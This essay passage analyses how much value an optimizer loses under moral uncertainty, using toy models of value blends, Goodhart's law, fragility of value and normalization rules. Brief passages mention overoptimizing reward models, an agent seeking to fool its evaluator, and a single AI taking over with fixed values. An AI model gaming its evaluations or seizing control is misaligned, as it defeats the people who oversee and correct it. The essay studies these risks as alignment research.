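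As a simple model of this idea, suppose that every candidate is an arrow of length 1 and that the optimizer can reach any point in a ball of radius 1 centred on the empty universe. The best outcome for a candidate is the tip of its own arrow, which scores 1. Suppose that there are *n* equally likely candidates and that the angle between any two arrows has the same cosine, *r*. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

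An outcome's score on the blend is its dot product with the average of the arrows. To find the squared length of that average, we add up the dot products of all *n*² ordered pairs of arrows and divide by *n*². An arrow paired with itself gives 1, which happens *n* times, and the other *n*(*n* − 1) pairs give *r*. The squared length is therefore (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The best outcome for the blend lies on the surface of the ball in the direction of the average arrow, and by symmetry it has the same score on every candidate:

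√[(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*].

An optimizer that picks one candidate at random and pursues only that one scores 1 on it and *r* on each of the others. Its expected score is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which is the square of its score from pursuing the blend. The results for ten candidates are as follows.

| Cosine between any two values | Score on every value when maximizing the blend | Expected score when pursuing one value at random |
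|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The blend's relative advantage is largest when the values have the least in common. At a cosine of 0.9, an optimizer could pick a candidate at random and still lose less than a tenth of the attainable value.

When the cosine *r* is above zero, the score on each candidate falls toward √*r* as more candidates are added, but never below it. With a cosine of 0.5, each of a million candidates would still score about 0.71. When the cosine is zero, the score keeps falling, and is only 0.03 for a thousand candidates.

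With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a cosine of 0.5, maximizing the blend gives scores of 0.90 on A, 0.78 on B and 0.72 on C. The loss from ignorance is 0.17, compared with 0.25 for pursuing A alone. With a cosine of 0, the loss rises to 0.38, as it was for exclusive candidates whose value is the square root of their share of the resources. The two cases are mathematically the same because the squares of the scores on the surface of the ball add up to 1, as the shares do.

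The ball is a generous assumption because its surface is rounded in every direction. Starting from the best outcome for one value, an optimizer could give up 1% of that value's score and gain 14% on a value at right angles to it. On a flat frontier, giving up 1% gains only 1%. How far the model's optimistic result applies to the real case depends on whether small sacrifices in one value can bring such large gains in another.

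### Whether good hybrids exist

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that hedonists who care only about bliss and objective list theorists who care mainly about wisdom could create a society of beings that are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought's 2026 essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a similar example, in which a hedonist makes a blissful society freer with little loss of pleasure, and someone who values freedom makes a free society more pleasant.

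Such a hybrid does better the more the two goals' needs overlap. Suppose that a mind built for either bliss or wisdom uses 60% of its resources on things that both require, such as energy and memory, and 40% on its particular goal. A mind with both would need 1.4 times the resources, so the same total would support 71% as many minds, for a score of 0.71 on both views. Splitting the resources between the two kinds of mind would give each view only 0.5. If the goals had no needs in common, a mind with both would need twice the resources, and the hybrid would do no better than the split.

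The hybrid's advantage over the split does not grow much with the number of views. A mind that served ten views on these terms would need 4.6 times as many resources as a mind that served one, and would give each view 0.22 instead of the 0.10 it would get from the split. The hybrid never does more than 2.5 times as well as the split, however many views there are.

Forethought argues that when two people with linear values trade, producing a hybrid good can at most double what they get. A hundredfold gain would require a single good that was nearly optimal for a hundred value systems, and Forethought does not expect such a good to exist in most cases. But an optimizer with two equally likely candidate value systems needs only a doubling to reduce its loss from half to nothing. Hybrids can therefore prevent the loss much more easily when an optimizer's credence is split among a few views than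 when it is spread over hundreds.

Even with only two views, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a hybrid use of resources would gain much if both views are linear and each has a very specific best use. They expect these best uses to become less alike as technology improves. A life increasingly optimized for pleasure might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss, with few meaningful preferences left to satisfy. In the example above, a designer pursuing only bliss would keep removing whatever bliss did not require, probably including much of what a wise mind needs.

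The argument is stronger if a few uses of resources are far better than all the rest. *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, a short post, uses simulations to compare options that have two scores, such as the popularity and effectiveness of projects to help wild animals. When both scores are normally distributed, the frontier bulges outward. When both are lognormally distributed, so that a few options score many times higher than the typical one, the frontier curves inward and the extremes beat the compromises. When one score is normal and the other lognormal, the frontier looks almost straight.

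Whether a hybrid design that serves two views beats splitting resources between specialized designs depends on how scores are distributed, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there are a million possible designs for a mind, and a design's score on one view is unrelated to its score on the other. The best design for either view has a one-in-a-million score on that view. The best design for both has only about a one-in-a-thousand score on each, since a thousandth of a thousandth is a millionth. On a normal distribution centred on zero, a one-in-a-thousand score is about 65% of a one-in-a-million score, so the hybrid beats an even split, which gives each view 50%. On a lognormal distribution (with a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm), it is only about 19%, so the split is much better. With a trillion designs to choose from, this figure falls to about 10%. Better technology could therefore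 improve every design and still make hybrids worse relative to specialized ones.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that value per unit of cost probably has such a fat-tailed distribution. Their evidence includes a preliminary survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey somewhat supports the lognormal case, but it is not evidence about whether the scores are independent. The scores for hedonism and the objective list view are probably not fully independent, since both views count happiness, and any positive correlation makes good hybrids easier to find.

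Views that sound alike do not necessarily overlap more. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both think that worship is what matters, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so either of them probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with the other. The cosine in the arrow model therefore has to reflect which outcomes two views favour, and we cannot infer it from how similar their principles sound. (Slightly different versions of the same view may also conflict in this way.)

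If no hybrid is close to the best on every view, there may still be a lesser good that every view values. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilizations. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good and cares almost nothing about other people's simulations. If everyone switches to the shared good, each person gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off.

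The same arithmetic applies to a single optimizer with a million equally likely candidates. Devoting everything to one candidate's favourite project gives a blend score of one millionth. Devoting everything to the shared good raises the score to one thousandth, which is a thousand times better but still loses 99.9% of the attainable value.

### Values that oppose each other

In the arrow model, two equally likely values that point in opposite directions average to zero. Every reachable outcome then has a blend score of 0, no better than an empty universe, and the loss from ignorance is 1. If the credences are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the optimizer pursues the likelier value, which gives an expected score of only 0.2 and a score of −1 on the other value. With more than two candidate values, milder conflicts can have the same effect. Three equally likely values at 120 degrees to one another also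 average to zero, although the cosine between any two is only −0.5.

Agreement on one issue can offset much of the opposition on another. Tomasik quotes a proposal that Toby Ord made in 2008 for charities that campaign for and against gun control. Their spending largely cancels out, so they could each redirect some of it to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries. If each side cared as much about that cause as about gun control, their arrows would be at right angles, and each side would get 0.71 in the ball model.

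In Armstrong's example of conflict, one square earns 1.5 points under one reward function and −0.1 under the other, and a second square earns the reverse. A reader objected that these scores add up to 1.4, more than the 1.2 for the cooperative squares, and Armstrong agreed that he was wrong to originally call the problem "negative-sum". But if we rescale each function so that its best attainable outcome is worth 1, the robot does lose the most when the functions conflict. It loses 0.53 in that case, compared with 0.50 when they are merely exclusive and 0.40 when they cooperate. The extra half point in the conflict example raises both the best attainable score and the score the robot achieves.

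The best-known real conflict is between filling space with flourishing lives and minimizing suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that widespread settlement of other star systems might be a moral catastrophe on some suffering-focused views, while on other views an empty cosmos would mean losing most possible value.

Suppose C, which has credence 0.2, is the view that only suffering matters and that there should be as little of it as possible. An empty universe may then be the best attainable outcome on C, so the usual scale, which scores the empty universe 0 and the best outcome 1, no longer works. We can instead score the empty universe 0 on C and worse outcomes below 0. If filling the universe with the hybrid good still scores 0.7 on A and 0.8 on B but −*k* on C, because some of the inhabitants suffer, the blend's score is 0.59 − 0.2*k*.

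If these are the only options, the optimizer will settle the universe whenever *k* is below 2.95. If *k* is 2, settling has a blend score of 0.19, so the optimizer will do it despite a one-in-five chance that the result is much worse than leaving the universe empty. The loss from ignorance is then 0.61. If *k* is above 2.95, the optimizer will leave the universe empty and the loss will be 0.8, all of it on A and B.

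The loss is much smaller if the suffering is only a by-product. Suppose the optimizer can prevent 95% of the suffering by giving up 5% of the value on A and B. With *k* at 2, the blend's score rises to 0.54 and the loss from ignorance falls to 0.26. Tomasik suggests this kind of concession, in which people who want to reduce suffering could pay others to use computer programs that do not suffer, even if these are slightly more expensive to run.

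An optimizer cannot make this kind of concession when one candidate values what another condemns. Tomasik quotes the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, who holds that respecting nature includes respecting the painful killings that sustain life. If a view like this called for wild ecosystems on as many planets as possible, an optimizer could not remove predation without removing part of what the view values.

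Forethought expects that most people's values aren't directly opposed, though the essay offers no data. Even if that is right, the candidate values in an optimizer's mixture may conflict more often than ordinary people's values do, because most people care about both happiness and suffering, while a moral theory may be an extreme version of just one of these concerns.

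## Near misses: how much a slightly wrong value loses

In the running example, an optimizer that pursued a near miss to A scored 0.2 on A, but that number was a placeholder. Some writers on AI risk think the real number would usually be close to zero. In the best-known statement of this view, *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has reliably inherited human morals in detail.

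Yudkowsky supports the claim by imagining minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. A mind that wanted the feelings people enjoy, but did not care whether they corresponded to anything real, might feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. Another might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. He adds that not every omission would lose this much. According to *In Praise of Boredom*, losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

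Yudkowsky argues that most optimizers would explore only as much as was useful for their goals, and would then repeat the best thing they had found without tiring of it. Humans want novelty for its own sake because we evolved to, and other intelligent minds need not share that desire.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a more general claim, that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong value function tends to produce worthless or horrible outcomes. This claim goes well beyond Yudkowsky's examples, which show at most that a few particular omissions would be ruinous.

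### What "slightly wrong" has to mean

The general claim is false if "slightly wrong" means that the near miss gives every outcome nearly the right score. If no score is off by more than 0.01, the outcome the optimizer chooses is at most 0.02 worse than the best one, however hard the optimizer searches. In the worst case, the chosen outcome's score is 0.01 too high and the best outcome's score is 0.01 too low.

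A ruinous near miss must therefore be badly wrong about some outcomes, including the one it ranks highest. A value function that leaves out variety, but is otherwise defined much like the true one, can score ordinary societies almost correctly because they all contain plenty of variety. But it may give a score of 1 to a universe of identical lives that is really worth almost nothing, and cases like this are the ones that matter when the optimizer is powerful.

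### Why the extremes come apart

Carlsmith reconstructs the general argument from the literature on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The argument assumes that the true values and the near miss are correlated within some limited range of outcomes. Extreme optimization searches a far larger range, where the correlation no longer holds, so the fact that an outcome has the highest possible score on the near miss is no evidence about its true value. We should then expect that outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth roughly nothing.

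Scott Alexander, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, describes how moralities that agree in everyday cases diverge in extreme ones. Utilitarian, religious and rule-based moralities all recommend charity and condemn stealing from the poor, because people developed them to fit the same everyday judgements. Taken to extremes, he suggests, utilitarian morality recommends tiling the universe with rats on heroin, religious morality recommends singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and rule-based morality recommends libertarianism. He compares them to train lines that share a track through the city and then end up on opposite sides of the map.

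Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, and says its defenders need to explain when and why the correlation stops holding. The last step also depends on what the true values are. If only suffering matters, a random arrangement of matter is close to ideal because it contains no suffering.

### When strong selection stops working

Several researchers have worked out when a proxy's correlation with true value persists under strong selection. They write an option's proxy score as its true value *V* plus an error *X*. They model optimization as choosing at random among the options whose score exceeds a threshold, and ask what happens to the average *V* as the threshold rises.

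If *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variances, an option with a total score of 10 has an expected *V* of 5. On average, half of the score comes from *X*, but a higher score still means a higher expected *V*. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare that a high total most likely comes from a fairly high *V* and a fairly high *X* together.

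The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose *V* is normal with a standard deviation of 1, while *X* exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*³. Then *V* exceeds 10 with probability of about 10⁻²³, while *X* does so with probability 1/1000. Nearly every option that scores far above 10 does so because of a large error, and its true value is only average.

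Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Selection becomes useless in the limit if the error is independent of the true value *V*, subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and heavier-tailed than *V* by a sufficient margin. If the independent error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and *V* has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as selection gets stronger. When both the error and the true value have heavy tails, the heavier one dominates. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the research as showing that optimization stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail, and that results get worse as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

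If the best attainable outcome is worth 1, true value cannot grow without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) covers a case of this kind, in which the options' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution. Stronger selection then raises the expected true value up to a point, after which it stays constant. The table gives that final level for two sizes of exponential error, and the corresponding results for other errors.

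| Distribution of the independent error | Expected true value under extremely strong selection |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 |
| Exponential, with a mean of 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Exponential, with a mean of 1 | 0.58 |
| Power law (heavy-tailed) | 0.50, the same as a random option |

A high overall correlation between the proxy and the true goal gives little protection against heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995 and, by the same formula, safely selecting the top millionth would require one within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of perfect.

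#### Errors that are largest where value is lowest

These results assume that the error is independent of the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. If the true value and the error are both normally distributed and the true value varies more, selection still helps, though a correlation between them changes how much. In the paper's other case, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to occur where the true value is small. Strong selection then drives the expected true value to its minimum. With one choice of the tail's shape, doubling the threshold cuts the expected true value to a quarter.

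Even light-tailed errors can cause problems if they depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which *V* is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exactly right about every option whose true value is more than one standard deviation from average. For the other options, the proxy's errors are normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An extremely high score is then much more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an excellent option with none. No amount of selection raises the expected true value beyond about one standard deviation above average.

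Omitting a value produces dependent errors of this kind. For example, a proxy that leaves out variety overrates repetitive futures the most, and these have the least true value. Theorems about independent errors therefore offer little reassurance about Yudkowsky's examples.

Dependence between errors and quality seems to matter in practice too. Kwa and colleagues examined small reward models, which learn from human ratings to score text. One model's scores for 16,000 passages generated by a language model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. But earlier research had found that optimizing text too hard for a reward model's score eventually makes the text worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the text's quality.

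### Value as a product of factors

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give a different reason for fragility. The value of the future may be something like the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A very low score on any one factor would then make the product low, so a future of happy, free clones could be far from ideal because it lacks diversity. They compare this to a person whose life goes well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression. That one problem may leave the person's wellbeing much closer to the median than to that of the best lives.

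In Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, the value of the future is the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, so the expected value of the future is 2^(−*N*). With five factors, this is about 0.03, and the median future is worth only about 0.009. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, which is worth about 0.64 in this five-factor case. Only about 0.6% of futures are at least half as good as that.

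The model describes a future that nobody steers, whereas an optimizer pursuing a near miss would steer most of the factors very well. If it raised four factors to 1 and left the fifth to chance, the expected value would be 0.5 rather than 0.03. The optimizer would lose nearly everything only if it pushed the fifth factor towards zero.

Competition for resources can have this effect. A reader's comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* summarizes a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which people care about several features of the world and increasing any one uses up limited resources. If the optimizer's objective includes only some of these features, it sacrifices all the others. The reader objects that the model rules out improvements that take nothing from the other features, such as sleeping in a bed rather than on the floor. The objection is fair for ordinary life, but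 a powerful optimizer would already have made every such improvement, so it could gain more of what it wanted only by taking resources from something else.

Suppose an optimizer has ten units of resources to divide among ten factors, one of which is variety. The level of each factor equals the resources devoted to it, and true value is the product of the ten levels. For a fixed total, a product is largest when its factors are equal, so the best plan gives one unit to each factor, for a true value of 1. An optimizer whose value function omits variety will give 1.11 units to each of the other nine factors and none to variety. This plan scores 2.58 times as high as the equal one on the optimizer's value function, but its true value is zero.

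### Fat-tailed value

An optimizer can also be roughly right about every component of value and still make the wrong thing. On a view where value is linear in resources, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the ideal future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it might be as large as a planet, or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer running a brief experience of bliss. An optimizer with slightly wrong values will probably favour a slightly different arrangement, and the loss depends on how much more value the best arrangement produces than similar ones.

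They expect the difference to be large because they think this kind of value is probably fat-tailed. Besides the survey of intense experiences, they point to the fat tails of wealth, city sizes and scientific citations. They also cite Dostoevsky, who said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness he felt during his epileptic episodes, though they suspect he was exaggerating. Their argument holds even if they are unsure that the distribution is fat-tailed. If it might be either fat-tailed or thin-tailed, nearly all of the probability of extreme values comes from the fat-tailed possibility, so the expected distribution is also fat-tailed.

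For a rough estimate, suppose that scores on a near miss and on the true values have a correlation of 0.9 across all possible designs for a mind. If the scores are normally distributed, the design that scores highest on the near miss will typically have 90% of the true value of the best design. If they are lognormal (with a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithms, and a correlation of 0.9 between the logarithms), that share falls as the number of possible designs grows.

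| Number of possible designs | Typical share of attainable value, normal scores | Typical share, lognormal scores |
|---|---|---|
| A million | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| A trillion | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.90 | 0.12 |

In the lognormal case, the true value of the chosen design keeps rising as the search widens, which Majka and El-Mhamdi would call benign. But the best attainable value rises faster, so the share of it lost by not knowing the true values still approaches 100%.

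In the model where error is added to the true value, a heavy tail on the true value makes a near miss less harmful, because extremely high scores are then likely to be genuine. The lognormal calculation gives a worse result because its errors multiply the true value and so grow with it. Proportional errors seem more realistic, since a misunderstanding of happiness would presumably distort the scores of extremely happy minds more than those of mildly happy ones. But the size of the loss depends heavily on this assumption and on the spread of the distribution, and nobody has measured either for minds that do not yet exist.

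### Two replies

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI risk, doubts that small errors would usually be as bad as Yudkowsky's examples. Someone writing down a definition of value might forget consciousness, just as someone describing a face might forget the nostrils. A machine learning system would make a different kind of mistake because it learns from many examples, and its imperfect idea of a face usually still looks very much like a face.

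The ten-factor example does support Grace's claim that underweighting a factor is much less harmful than omitting it. Suppose the near miss includes all ten factors but raises variety to a power p below 1, so that variety counts for less than it should. The optimizer then gives variety p times as much as it gives each of the other factors.

| Weight on variety, compared with each other factor | True value achieved |
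|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.00 |

An optimizer could give variety half its correct weight and still lose only 16% of the attainable value. The loss becomes nearly total only when it gives variety almost no weight.

The comparison with faces is weaker, because a typical face according to a learned model is different from the image the model scores highest. Researchers searching for the images that most strongly activate part of a neural network have often found noisy patterns that resemble nothing in particular. Grace's reply therefore works best if a system's learned values remain accurate for outcomes very unlike its training examples.

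Grace also questions the assumption that a single AI system would suddenly take over the world, with its values fixed forever. If people could keep correcting the system, they might fix a small error before it did much harm. Ongoing correction makes a permanent mistake less likely, but it doesn't reduce the loss if one happens.

AI researcher Alex Turner argues that the question of whether value is fragile is incomplete, because the answer depends on how the values differ and on the process that turns them into outcomes. For example, an agent that chose at random from the best 1% of its options might do much less damage with a flawed goal than one that always chose the highest-scoring option.

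Turner also thinks the usual picture misdescribes how values work. One student might care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, but both will probably do well at school, because their values influence their decisions without being targets to maximize. Turner contrasts a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about being judged hard-working by their mother. The second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her, while the first would avoid plans that only seemed to involve hard work.

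This is a good reply to the worry that an agent will exploit mistakes in its own evaluations, but it is less effective against a real difference in values. An agent that values happiness but not variety makes no such mistake when it fills the universe with identical happy lives. Turner's point about the process matters more for the size of the loss, because all the calculations above assume an optimizer that chooses whatever scores highest.

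### Near misses between people

Carlsmith observes that the argument from extremes applies to any two sets of values, including those of two people. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that had no connection to reality, both of which Yudkowsky uses as examples of lost value. Classical utilitarians could split into factions with slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure, and each faction might regard the others' ideal universes as almost worthless.

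Taken far enough, this reasoning would lead people to trust only their present selves, since even reading a book might change their values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion and thinks many people's values would lead to much better futures than a universe full of paperclips. But a defender of the argument needs to explain why small differences in values would be ruinous between people and machines but harmless between people. One possible explanation is that people would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

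If small differences do matter this much, an optimizer's credences may be spread more thinly than they look. In the running example, A has a credence of 0.5. Suppose A is hedonism, which comes in a hundred equally likely versions, each worthless by the standards of the others. Each version then has a credence of only 0.005. With linear values and no good hybrids, the optimizer would do best to devote everything to B, and the expected loss would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. It would rise further if B also came in many versions. The actual loss depends on whether a compromise among near misses is as bad as each of them would be alone.

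### Does the blend inherit the fragility?

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies for the same goal could make optimization more robust. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* proposes averaging many independent evaluations, but notes that true independence would be very hard to achieve.

Averaging reduces random errors, but it does not remove heavy tails. Suppose each of ten independent evaluations has an error that exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³. A large average error then usually comes from one error ten times as large. Any of the ten errors can be this large, each with probability 1/(10*x*)³, so the average error exceeds *x* with a probability of about 1/(100*x*³). Large errors become a hundred times rarer, but the tail has the same shape, so a strong enough search will still find options whose high scores come from error.

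Averaging can help much more with omissions. In the earlier example of ten units divided among ten factors, suppose the optimizer has ten equally likely candidate values, each omitting a different factor. If it maximizes any one candidate alone, it sets the factor that candidate omits to zero and destroys all the true value.

If the optimizer maximizes the blend, nothing is lost. Take any two factors, with levels *x* and *y*, and hold the other eight fixed. Eight of the candidates include both factors, so their scores are proportional to *xy*. One candidate includes only *x* and another only *y*, so their combined contribution is proportional to *x* + *y*. If *x* and *y* differ, making them equal while keeping their total fixed increases *xy* and so improves the blend. The optimizer therefore gives each of the ten factors one unit, which is also the plan with the highest true value.

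The optimizer would underestimate how well it had done. The equal plan scores 1 under each candidate, compared with 2.58 for that candidate's own best plan, so an optimizer that believed one of the ten candidates to be exactly right would expect to lose 61% of the attainable value. That estimate would be correct if the omitted factor really didn't matter, because the equal plan would waste resources on it. In this example all ten factors matter, so the equal plan loses nothing.

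A split could do as well as the blend or lose everything. Suppose each candidate controls a tenth of the galaxies and uses them in the way it rates best. Across the universe, every factor gets the same total, so nothing is lost if the factors only have to exist somewhere. But each galaxy lacks one factor, so if the factors have to occur together, as happiness and consciousness presumably do, every galaxy is worthless. The blend avoids this because it can put all ten factors in every galaxy.

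#### What the example assumes

The blend's success depends on the candidates being about equally likely. If one candidate is more likely than the others, which share the remaining credence equally, the blend gives less weight to the factor that candidate omits.

| Credence in the likeliest candidate | True value achieved by maximizing the blend |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 0.40 | 0.72 |
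| 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 or more | 0.00 |

To see why everything is lost at one half, suppose the omitted factor gets no resources, so every candidate that includes it scores zero. Moving a small amount of resources to this factor raises those candidates' scores at the same rate as it lowers the likeliest candidate's score. The move therefore improves the blend only if the other candidates together have more than half of the credence.

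The same threshold applies with any number of factors. In the running example, suppose true value is the product of three factors, and A, B and C each omit a different one. With credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the optimizer gives nothing to the factor that A omits, so all the true value is lost. With credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it achieves 95% of the attainable value.

The candidates also have to multiply their factors. If each one added up its nine factors instead, every division of the ten units would score the same on the blend, so the optimizer could put all ten into one factor rather than divide them equally. And every factor has to appear in some of the candidates, because the optimizer has no reason to give units to a factor that all of them omit.

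Finally, the example assumes that all ten candidates use the same scale. Multiplying one candidate's scores by nine would have the same effect on the blend as raising its credence to one half, so the factor this candidate omits would get nothing.

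## Putting rival values on one scale

In the ten-factor example, multiplying one candidate's scores by nine was enough to ruin the blend. The scale used so far prevents this by setting every candidate's best attainable outcome at 1, but that choice was arbitrary.

### Why a blend needs a common unit

Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, compare two populations. One has four people with an average wellbeing of 50 (200 in total), and the other has sixteen people with an average of 25 (400 in total). Suppose an agent gives equal credence to the average view, which ranks populations by average wellbeing, and the total view, which ranks them by the sum. With these numbers unscaled, the larger population's expected value is higher by 87.5. But multiplying the average view's numbers by a million would represent that view just as well, and the smaller population's expected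 value would then be higher by about 12.5 million. The smaller population ranks higher with any multiplier above 8.

The running example is even more sensitive to the choice of scale. On the usual scale, the optimizer's best option is the hybrid good, with a blend score of 0.59. If C's unit were three times as large, devoting the whole universe to C would score 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the optimizer would do that even though C is its least likely candidate.

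If nobody chooses the units deliberately, the blend tends to favour whichever value function can reach the highest numbers. Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If the total view is measured in total happiness and the average view in average happiness, an agent should adopt the policy unless it is more than 99.99999999% confident in the average view.

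In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong adds an exponential view, which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. Under this view, a world of ten thousand people scores about 10³⁰¹⁰ times their average utility, so even a credence of one in 10³⁰⁰⁰ in it would settle the decision.

### Rules for choosing the unit

A normalization rule prevents this by dividing each value function by some measure of how widely its scores vary. It does not need to set a common zero point, because adding a constant to a function changes every option's score by the same amount. The main rules differ in which measure they equalize across the candidate value functions.

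| Rule | What it makes equal |
|---|---|
| Range | The gap between the best option and the worst |
| Max-mean | The gap between the best option and the average |
| Mean-min | The gap between the average option and the worst |
| Variance | The average squared distance of options from the mean |
| Mean difference | The average gap between two options picked at random |
| Median deviation | The average distance of options from the median |

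The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a range rule for moral theories. Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli mentioned the mean-min and max-mean rules mainly to argue that choosing the range was arbitrary. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord added the other three and tentatively concluded that variance is best. None of the rules can rescale a function that scores every option the same, but such a function doesn't affect the choice.

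A small example shows how much the rules can disagree. An agent has ten options and two candidate values, A and B, with credences of 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B. A scores option X at 1 and everything else at 0. B scores five other options at 1 and the rest at 0, so four options score 0 under both.

Both functions already run from 0 to 1, so the range rule leaves them unchanged. X scores 0.4 and each of B's options scores 0.6. The variance rule divides each function by its standard deviation. A's mean is 0.1, so its standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. B's mean is 0.5, so its standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. X therefore scores 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, and each of B's options scores 0.6/0.5 = 1.20.

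| Rule | Score of X | Score of each of B's options | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.40 | 0.60 | B's options |
| Max-mean | 0.44 | 1.20 | B's options |
| Variance | 1.33 | 1.20 | X |
| Mean difference | 2.22 | 1.20 | X |
| Median deviation | 4.00 | 1.20 | X |
| Mean-min | 4.00 | 1.20 | X |

(Each rule has its own unit, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.)

In this case, the variance rule makes the agent act as if it were using the original scores with a credence of 0.53 in A. It also changes the expected loss from not knowing the true values. On the original scale, choosing X loses 60% of the attainable value in expectation, and choosing one of B's options loses 40%. On the variance scale, these losses are 47% and 53%.

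The rules agree when the candidates have the same shape. If A, B and C are linear and exclusive, and the options are all the ways of dividing the galaxies, with no candidate favoured over another, the three functions have the same range, mean and variance. The expected loss in the running example is therefore 0.5 under every rule. The rules disagree only when the candidates have different shapes, for example when one view is easy to satisfy and another is not.

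### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a principle of equal say, which holds that candidates with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They reject the range rule because of cases like Sophie's. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian view bounded at ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolutist view on which lying is always wrong. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. The range rule treats this lie as being as bad on the absolutist view as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Under this rule, she must not lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

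The max-mean and mean-min rules fail a different test because they give unequal weight to a function and its mirror image, when equal influence seems fair. Suppose A from the ten-option case is reversed, so that X scores 0 and the other nine options score 1. The gap between best and average is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for its mirror image, so the max-mean rule gives the mirror image nine times the weight of A. The mean-min rule does the reverse.

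#### Distance from indifference

In the first positive argument, a value function is a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. With two options, a function that scores them −4 and 1 is the point (−4, 1). Functions that score all options the same lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on any choice, so a natural measure of a function's influence is its distance from this line.

The nearest point on the line to (−4, 1) is (−1.5, −1.5), where both coordinates equal the function's mean. The distance is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.54. For a function that scores the options 3 and 4, the distance is only 0.71, so we would have to multiply its scores by five to give it the same influence. With any fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances.

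The result depends on using straight-line distance. If we instead add up the differences along each coordinate, the same argument supports the median deviation rule, and if we count only the largest difference, it supports the range rule. Straight-line distance is the only one of the three that treats every direction alike, but the authors accept that this does not settle which distance to use.

#### Voting power

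Their other argument starts from the chance that a vote changes the result of an election. Suppose we do not know how an agent's credence is spread over value functions, and we add a little credence to one candidate value function. This can change the choice between two options only if they were nearly tied. The chance of this is proportional to the gap between the candidate's scores for the two options, because a larger gap can overturn a larger lead. Averaged over all pairs of options, the chance is proportional to the candidate's mean difference in scores, so scaling all candidates to have the same mean difference gives each the same chance of changing a decision.

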